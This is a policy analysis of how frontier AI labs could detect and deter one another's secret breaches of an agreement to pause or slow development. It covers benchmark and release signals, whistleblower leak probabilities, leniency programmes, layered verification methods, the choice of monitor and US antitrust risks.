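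Old scores can also shift by a few points because Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader, at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An analyst who compared Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's earlier 166 would have found an eight-point jump, or nearly seven months of progress.

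Even a perfectly measured jump in scores would not show what caused it. The cause could be more training compute, which would matter under a compute cap, or better methods that need no extra chips. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, and 96 days later its o1 scored 142.7, a bigger jump than Fable 5.2's. Both were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the yearly rise in the best score nearly doubled, from about 8 points to about 15, at roughly the time these models appeared, so a monitor who treated every change of pace as a breach would have accused the whole industry.

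A model can also score higher by using more computation per answer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements from a different index, on which Fable 5.2 also came first. It averaged 45 minutes per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. This extra computation happens during inference, so it wouldn't count towards a cap on training FLOP.

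A lab may also have tuned its model to the benchmarks by training it on very similar problems, in which case the model should do noticeably worse on unfamiliar work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried them on real tasks from the organisation. This doesn't prove tuning, since real work also needs skills that the benchmarks don't measure. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from specialised fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The benchmarks themselves can also be flawed. In its October reviews, Epoch AI reached a verdict on four benchmarks and judged three of them flawed.

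The pattern of scores across subjects may help a little. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. An uneven rise like this suggests training aimed at particular skills, while a much larger pre-training run would probably raise most scores together. But a lab can do both at once, and even with inside access to Anthropic, METR was left with a wide range of plausible estimates of its pace. A cheating lab could also release a weakened model that stayed on trend, so a normal score doesn't show that a lab is complying.

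### Release dates and prices

Release dates are too irregular for a breach to stand out. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released seven successive versions from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The gaps ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 56. A lab could observe or ignore a 60-day wait without its release dates looking unusual. All seven releases fell on a Thursday, and one came on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that marketing and competition affect the dates at least as much as the end of training does.

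Timing becomes more useful when it conflicts with something the lab has declared. Suppose a 90-day pause ends and a lab releases a much stronger model two weeks later. If 100,000 H100s would have needed 90 days to train it, the lab must have done most of the training during the pause or before it. The lab could say it finished the model before the pause and used the pause for permitted safety tests. An auditor could check this against dated training logs, but a rival with only the release date could not.

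Prices are weaker evidence because a breach could push them either way. Extra chips might let a lab cut its prices, while a secret project that took chips from customers might force it to raise them or limit use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* listed Fable 5, released in June 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed the new model at $8 and $40, 20% less than Fable 5, and reported that it ran up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

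A 20% price cut in five months is easy to explain without hidden chips, though an analyst looking for them might find this combination suspicious. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task, given how much text Fable 5.2 produces.

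### How far products lag behind internal models

Labs finish models well before they release them, so even clear evidence from a product comes late. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) noted that OpenAI had a model capable of gold-medal performance in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not release it for months. Delaney and Acharya saw this as part of a growing pattern in which companies have considerably stronger systems internally than the public can use.

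Exact figures for the delay between training a model and releasing it are rare. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The model was first released in June 2024, about seven months before he wrote, so the delay was roughly two to five months. If he meant the updated version released in October, the delay was roughly six to nine months.

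A model must exist before anyone can test it, so the time outside evaluators had with it before release is a minimum for how long the lab had it before release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect public information on how long outside evaluators had access before each release, and spot-checked the results. Many developers disclosed no duration, so the sample may not be typical.

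At the pace METR measured in November 2026, a two-month delay means the internal model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the public one. With a five-month delay the tasks are 2.6 times as long, and with a nine-month delay they are 5.7 times as long.

These delays are too long for the deadlines an agreement would need. Rivals would have to catch a lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents by day 30 of a 90-day run. If the lab finished the run and held the model for two to five months before releasing it, rivals would first see the model five to eight months after the run began. Evidence that late could still support a penalty, and the prospect of a penalty might deter a patient lab. But a lab that wanted the model only for its own research would have no reason to release it.

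## Leaks, whistleblowers and rewards for confessing

Even if a lab never releases a forbidden model, some of its staff will know about it. Baker and colleagues list who could expose each kind of breach. A false declaration about a model involves the researchers who built it and the managers who approved the lie. Secret training on declared chips also involves the people who run the cluster. A hidden site adds builders, technicians, guards, suppliers, and the finance and legal staff who handle its paperwork.

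These groups can be large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 named 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254. Such lists leave out most technicians and suppliers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to work for a wide range of claims.

### What keeps insiders quiet

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing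 concerns.

Equity discourages disclosure even without such a clause. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $1 million if news of a breach cuts the share price by a fifth, and may gain if the secret project succeeds. Foreign staff have more to lose, because a worker in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses their job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Others stay quiet out of loyalty, perhaps because they believe rival labs are cheating too.

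Some insiders won't realise that their lab has broken a rule. An engineer who uses a new model for research on the ninth day of a 14-day wait may not know when the wait began. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check what their lab has declared about their own work. They also suggest that all relevant employees regularly spend the same amount of time in an office the inspectors control, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informant.

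*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. Money was one motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. The sample contains only people who spoke up, so it can't show how many others in their position kept quiet.

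### The chance that someone talks

Suppose N people know about a breach and each has a probability r of disclosing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so within the year is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

| People who know | Within a year, r = 0.1% | Within a year, r = 1% | Within 30 days, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 15% |
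| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 56% |

For a team of 200, the two values of r give monthly chances of disclosure of about 1.7% and 15%. In the earlier worked example, deterring a patient lab required a 3% monthly chance of exposure, and deterring an impatient one required 11%. For a team of this size, r would therefore have to be about 0.2% a year to deter the patient lab and 0.7% to deter the impatient one, assuming that the other labs heard every disclosure immediately and believed it.

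The last column is less encouraging because rivals may have only 30 days to catch a 90-day training run. Even at r = 1%, a team of 200 would probably still have kept the secret by then. Staff who learned of the plan beforehand would have more time to report it, but people often hesitate. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years, longer than any of the lags the deterrence formula allowed.

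The assumption that people decide independently also makes the formula too optimistic. Colleagues share managers, incentives and beliefs, and outsiders can't tell how loyal a particular team is. Suppose a team of 200 is equally likely to be very loyal, with an r of 0.01%, or uneasy, with an r of 1%. The true chance of a disclosure within a year is 44%, but putting the average r into the formula gives 64%.

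### Estimating r from old scandals

Nobody has measured r for an AI lab. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took an upper estimate of how many people were involved and how many years the secret lasted. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for r.

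This gave each person a yearly chance of disclosing the secret of about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI. For a team of 200, these rates imply a 0.08% to 4.8% chance of disclosure each year. Grimes chose inputs that favoured the conspirators to show that, even so, a faked moon landing would have come out within about four years.

His full model treats the result of the simple formula as the expected number of leaks per year. This makes almost no difference for small teams, but for very large ones it caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, however many people know. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a separate error in the equations for groups that grow or shrink, which didn't affect his main results.

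*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) identifies two larger problems, which push the estimate in opposite directions. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, so r may be too high. But he also counted whole workforces, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, when far fewer people knew about PRISM, which makes r too low. The second error can be very large. Grimes used 500 people for the FBI, though only 28 examiners worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 in place of 500, his method gives an r of 0.44%, and a team of 200 would have a 58% chance of exposure within a year. The estimates range from 0.08% to 58%, which is too wide a range to base an agreement on.

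Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, also points out that the three people who exposed these secrets were colleagues who came across the wrongdoing and had not taken part in it. A cheating lab would therefore have to worry about everyone who might find out, which makes N larger than the project team. But a secret training run, like many schemes, needs only temporary secrecy.

### Splitting the work into cells

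A lab can reduce N by dividing a project into cells that each know only their own part. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and small organisations as the obvious ways to get around whistleblowers. Suppose 200 people who all know the plan could finish a forbidden project in six months, while a core of 20 who know it would need a year, with everyone else believing their work is permitted. At r = 1% a year, using the core of 20 cuts the chance of a disclosure before the project ends from 63% to 18%. Deterring even the patient lab would require an r of about 2% a year for the core of 20, ten times what a team of 200 requires.

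Keeping staff ignorant of a project's purpose slows the project down, because people who don't know what they are building can't spot each other's mistakes or suggest a better approach. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a computing group at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months while its members didn't know what the problems were for, and nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. This is only an anecdote, but even a twofold slowdown would double the time in which power meters, inspectors and chip records might reveal the project. The cover story can also fail if an engineer in one cell sees that the lab's declaration doesn't match the work.

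AI agents could let a lab limit how many people know about a violation without losing as much speed. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken detection methods that depend on staff, though managers and data-centre technicians would probably remain. They mention training AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab could remove that training, but whoever removed it would also know about the violation.

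### A secret shared by thousands

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on germ weapons. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Western governments had no detailed account from a senior insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

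If 30,000 people had known for 15 years, even Grimes's lowest rate would imply an 84% chance of exposure. Most knew only their own part, but if just 1,000 had understood the programme and each had an r of 0.1%, the chance of 15 years of silence would have been about three in ten million. Their actual r must have been far lower.

Partial leaks didn't settle the matter either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. An émigré magazine reported the outbreak within months, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts were still arguing about the cause in the late 1980s.

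Soviet weapons scientists couldn't resign and fly abroad, and the KGB watched them. Employees of American labs change jobs often and can call a journalist, so their r is probably much higher. The Soviet case is more relevant to agreements between states, or to a lab where the government has taken over a project and put its staff under secrecy laws. It also shows that a large workforce doesn't guarantee disclosure when the organisation controls what its members can do.

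### What insiders at AI labs have disclosed

People at AI labs do talk, but mostly about general dangers and their treatment by employers.

| Disclosure | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's departure and the open letter, 2024 | OpenAI's exit terms, and how confidentiality agreements silenced staff |
| Kokotajlo's account to The New York Times, June 2024 | Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI |
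| An Anthropic researcher's public resignation, September 2026 | The researcher's view that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" |
| Interviews with Axios, November 2026 | Fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that their unreleased models are too unsafe to release |

The test in India comes closest to secret defection from an agreement between labs, because Microsoft skipped a process it had set up jointly with another company. Microsoft first disputed this account and then confirmed it. The test took place in late 2022, but the public didn't learn of it until about a year and a half later, long after Microsoft had released the product.

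The resignation that Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* did not expose a particular breach, but it had political effects. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who called it a main motive for a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate. Mills's (2026) Axios story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Their willingness to talk to a reporter suggests that r isn't negligible, although sharing a widespread fear is safer than revealing a secret known to 20 colleagues.

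Staff also see what happens to colleagues who object. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and that uncertainty alone may keep other staff quiet. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites further firings at OpenAI as a reason not to rely on self-policing.

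### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or dangers. But a lab that breaks a promise to another lab may have committed no crime, and the danger may be hard to prove.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, it bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules. The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The first category is narrow because, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab that ended a 14-day wait five days early would rarely meet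 that threshold.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear exactly who qualifies. Other staff are protected only when they report a violation. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, according to the copy of the act published by the law firm Sidley.

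Large developers must implement the safety frameworks they publish and face civil penalties if they break the law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. If every member of an agreement wrote its promise into its published framework, a secret breach would probably violate SB 53, and an employee who reported it would have protection. A lab could still amend its framework, but it would have to do so publicly, which would warn the other members.

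The European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report infringements of the AI Act. A broken promise between companies isn't an infringement in itself, so the report would have to show that the lab had also breached a duty under the act, such as managing the risks of its most capable models.

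The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own protections. By mid-October, the defence bill had passed the full House but only the Armed Services Committee in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). None of these protections had become law by early December.

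Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this much broader than SB 53's catastrophic threshold. The bill might cover an employee who reported a secret training run that the labs had agreed was too dangerous, but probably not one who reported a small overrun of a compute cap.

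SB 53 also protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. The other members of an agreement need the information, but the law doesn't require officials to pass it on.

### What an agreement could add

Labs could close much of this gap by contract. Each could exempt reports to a shared auditor or embedded evaluator from its staff's confidentiality terms, promise not to retaliate, and guarantee that whistleblowers keep their vested equity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that leaders also declare covert work a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. Such a statement from a lab's chief executive would make it harder to recruit a secret team.

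Rewards may help too. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a secret is "defectible" if people who reveal it lose little and gain a lot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million and three whistleblowers received $83 million. If labs agreed on a $1 billion penalty for cheating, a 10% reward would be $100 million, 50 times the equity that Kokotajlo risked. The White House accord has no penalties, so labs would have to set aside money for rewards in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that others can confirm, to discourage invented ones.

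Money won't protect an employee from deportation. Beri and Baker recommend S visas, which the United States grants to some foreign informants. Only the government can issue them, so labs in a private agreement could promise at most legal help and a job offer from another member.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities offer companies a different reward. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess and cooperate escapes prosecution, while the others face full penalties. Even a firm that would prefer to keep the cartel going may rush to report it if it fears that another member will confess first.

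The United States introduced its leniency programme for cartels in 1978, but few firms used it until a 1993 reform made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller estimated that the reform raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. He couldn't observe undetected cartels, so he inferred both figures from a model of how discoveries rose after the reform and then fell below their earlier level.

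Bryant and Eckard estimated that, before the reform, a cartel's chance of being caught was at most 13% to 17% a year. A 62% increase would raise that to between 21% and 28% a year, or at most about 2.6% a month. That is nearly enough to deter the patient lab in the worked example, but far too little to deter the impatient one.

Leniency programmes for cartels would not carry over easily to labs. The companies in a cartel share a secret, so each can report the others. A lab that secretly breaks a safety agreement is deceiving the other members and usually has no partner among them. The programme would work as intended only if two labs cheated together.

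A lab that cheats alone could still confess in return for a lower penalty. In the earlier example, cheating earned an extra 2 a month and exposure brought a penalty of 20. If the lab sees an 18% chance of exposure over the next year, confessing saves it an expected 3.6, which is less than it gains from two months of cheating. At 87%, confessing saves it 17.4, or nearly nine months of gains. Leniency therefore adds little incentive to confess unless the lab already expects someone to talk. The agreement would also have to make immunity conditional on stopping the project and deleting the model. Otherwise, a lab could finish its training run, confess and keep its lead.

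Leniency looks more promising when offered to those who help a lab cheat. A hidden project may need a cloud company, a chip reseller, a builder and a few senior engineers, who would share a secret much as cartel members do. The labs could require every supplier to accept penalties for helping to conceal a breach, and waive the penalties for the first supplier to report it. A lab planning to cheat would then have to trust each supplier to stay silent, even though each would know that the others could gain by talking.

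Leniency could also backfire if the safety agreement itself violated competition law, because a member could then confess to the agreement and seek immunity under the existing US programme. Labs would need legal clearance for the agreement before using leniency to enforce it.

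## Combining the evidence and choosing who does the monitoring

A careful lab could evade any single detection method. Estimates of how many chips it has are too rough to rule out a hidden stock, its logs leave out work it never recorded, and a small loyal team may keep quiet for years. The members of an agreement would therefore need to use several methods at once and decide who runs them.

### What partial methods add up to

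Suppose three methods would catch a particular breach with chances of 50%, 40% and 30%. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

At least one method therefore catches the breach 79% of the time, although none does better than a coin toss.

If a single act of concealment defeats all three methods, the combined chance of detection may be no better than 50%, because the weaker methods succeed only when the strongest does. Most real cases probably fall in between. If in 30% of cases the lab finds a trick that defeats all three methods, and the methods are otherwise independent, the same three averages give a combined chance of 65%.

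A monitor choosing an extra method should therefore care more about why it fails than how often. A fourth method with a 45% chance of success adds nothing if every trick that defeats the first three also defeats it. A method with a 20% chance that fails independently of the others raises the combined chance of detection from 50% to 60%.

Whether detection methods fail independently can determine whether they deter a lab from cheating. In the earlier worked example, deterring an impatient lab required an 11% monthly chance of exposure. Three independent methods with a 4% monthly chance each would have a combined chance of 11.5%. If they always failed together, the combined chance would be only 4%, which would deter the patient lab but not the impatient one.

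A cheating lab will also look for the method that the monitors cover worst. The table uses invented detection rates to compare a forbidden training run on declared chips with the same run at a hidden site, where neither log checks nor power meters would work.

| Programme | Run on declared chips | Run at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Log checks (50%), power meters (40%) and whistleblowers (30%) | 79% | 30% |
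| The same, with log checks improved to 90% | 96% | 30% |
| The original three, plus chip tracking that exposes a hidden site 40% of the time | 79% | 58% |

Improving the best method makes no difference to a lab that already planned to use a hidden site. It would be more sensible to list the likely ways of cheating and make sure that at least two methods with different weaknesses work against each. For a hidden site, the two methods could be factory records of chips and reports from staff. If a lab starts using a new model for research before a 14-day wait is over, chip tracking is useless, but tamper-proof usage logs and staff reports might both work.

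Staff reports help in all of these cases, which is a good reason to start with them. But they fail if only a few loyal people know about the defection, so each case also needs a method that doesn't depend on staff coming forward. Each added method also brings its own false alarms.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Monitors must check that a lab produced its declared models and outputs as it claims, and that those models have the properties the rules require. Monitors must also account for the use of known data centres and confirm that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues' design has six layers, and they think each could verify compliance by itself if fully built.

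| Layer | Ready to start? | What it still needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Partly, since some chips already have versions of them | Better designs, and replacements for insecure chips | A weakness planted by a supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | No | Suitable taps and ways to analyse the traffic | An undeclared cable |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns of declared work | No | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a trusted computer for the reruns | Work disguised as something permitted |
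| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Legal protection and a trusted recipient | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Access to staff | People who lie well or know too little |
| National intelligence | Yes, for governments | Nothing new | Good secrecy |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. That is fair when comparing a power meter with a whistleblower, but layers of the same kind share more weaknesses. Chip features, taps and sensors all monitor known chips, so a hidden site could escape all three. A loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Because labs have no intelligence agencies, those two layers might be all they have left against a hidden site. They would need to add chip tracking and satellite searches.

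Labs could start with the layers that rely on people. The other layers still need research, for example on how much power a declared job should draw and how to recognise code written to fool a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, including voluntary ones at companies, and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices. Labs could begin both before agreeing to any limits.

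### What the Oxford report expects in five years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of agreement between states can be verified. They conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, which would include most limits on AI development, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

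In their main scheme for data centres, each side would install dedicated verification devices in its own data centres. The two sides would also set up a separate data centre that both had inspected, where they could run checks on confidential data without revealing it. Some other agreements could rely on existing hardware.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- training spread across many small sites loses little efficiency
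- better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- agreements have to cover even that secret work

Labs would still face the problems of scattered training and better algorithms. But an agreement among companies could exclude military systems. That would remove some of the hardest secrecy problems, so labs might need less than five years.

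Even a few years is a long time in this field. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 17 times in five years. New chips would take even longer, six to ten years by the earlier estimate. An agreement starting in 2027 would therefore have to rely on staff reports, interviews, embedded evaluators and outside estimates of chips and buildings. The parties could add devices as they passed their tests and tighten the agreement's limits at the same time.

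Harack and colleagues also find that outside observation is of limited use for checking what chips compute, so the choice of monitor depends largely on whom the labs would let in.

### Four possible monitors

| Monitor | Access | Powers | Conflicts of interest | Likely trust among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | Public evidence, and whatever a contract allows | Contractual penalties, or a return to racing | They gain from each other's secrets and delays | Low |
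| Industry body | What members agree to report | Suspension or expulsion | Its members usually fund and govern it | Moderate, but lower among labs that haven't joined |
| Independent evaluator | Inside access, if the lab consents | Warnings to members, or published findings | It needs the labs' goodwill and perhaps their money | Fairly high, if all the labs accept it |
| Government | Compulsory access, if the law provides it | Fines and orders to stop | It may want its own country's labs to win, or be their customer | Depends on the government, and low among foreign labs |

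Rival labs have the strongest motive to find a breach and the expertise to recognise one, but they are also the worst choice to receive each other's training schedules. Alaga and Schuett point out that a lab that has fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also lists Amazon and Meta as members. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Forum could make pausing a condition of membership and pass on notices when a member's model failed a safety test. It would not run the tests, so it would still depend on someone else's evidence. xAI isn't on Just Security's list, and the threat of expulsion would have no effect on a lab that had never joined.

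An independent evaluator can get closer to the evidence. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could serve as a shared auditor for several labs, ARC Evals, which later became METR. They expected labs to be wary of giving one auditor so much power, because a pause could cost a lab billions of dollars. Letting each lab choose its own auditor would reduce this concern, but the auditors might apply different thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That would allow separate auditors, so an agreement would still need common tests and a rule about what the auditors tell one another.

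Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties back it. He is right about enforcement, but an evaluator that cannot impose penalties can still tell other labs that a member is cheating, and those labs can respond by racing.

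A government can supply the missing powers but may lack the staff. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its evaluation deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to finish evaluations on time. The institute also thinks that with only about five frontier labs, having the government run assessments could be faster than building a market of private assessors.

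Political control is another concern. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has opened a broad inquiry into possible deception by AI companies. A lab that publicly promised to respect a limit and secretly broke it might be deceiving its customers, so such an inquiry could in principle expose a breach. Former FTC chair Lina Khan advised treating reports of the administration's investigations with great scepticism because the FTC's current chair has said the president makes the decisions. Labs might fear that such an agency would go easy on a rival with better political connections.

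Dividing the work seems better than choosing one monitor. Rival labs could watch public evidence and pass their suspicions to a shared evaluator, which would investigate inside the suspected lab. A government could make the lab let the evaluator in and act on its findings. The evaluator would report only whether a member had complied, so rivals would learn less about each other's plans. This would also reduce a legal risk of an agreement.

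### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can make them legal.

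Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a coordinated pause in this way, since the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The clear commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also make the legal problem worse, because they help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

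Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

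Exchanging information creates a separate risk, because rivals who know each other's plans can avoid competing without agreeing to. According to an earlier article in Lawfare, legal uncertainty is greater where labs share unreleased models and confidential safety research. Verification requires chip counts, training schedules and test scores, which would be just as sensitive.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the essay and same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google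 DeepMind. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, adds that the complaint uses Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The case shows how little room labs may have to adopt restraint without legal risk. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab acting alone faces little risk, but several labs that announce similar restraint on the same day can appear to have agreed.

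### Exemptions, guidance and a neutral third party

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, because having both could protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

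The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow, for instance through "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One panellist objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably rules that out. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law.

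Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Just Security is less optimistic because agency reviews often take months. That delay is a serious problem when labs must respond to an urgent danger, but less so for a long-term agreement they have time to negotiate. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department began a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Felstead would like the inquiry to clarify when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason.

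A neutral auditor would help with one of the two legal problems. If each lab signed a separate contract with the auditor, only the auditor would receive sensitive data, and rivals would learn only whether the lab had been found compliant. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate agreements with a third party would avoid competition law problems, but stressed that they were not experts in that law. Felstead finds this structure more defensible than a direct agreement, but not safe. One lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so the contracts together could look like an agreement to limit output.

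Monitors could verify compliance with a cap on chips or a pause much more easily than compliance with a shared testing standard. But a cap or pause seems harder for labs to defend in court, because it looks more like a cartel restricting output.

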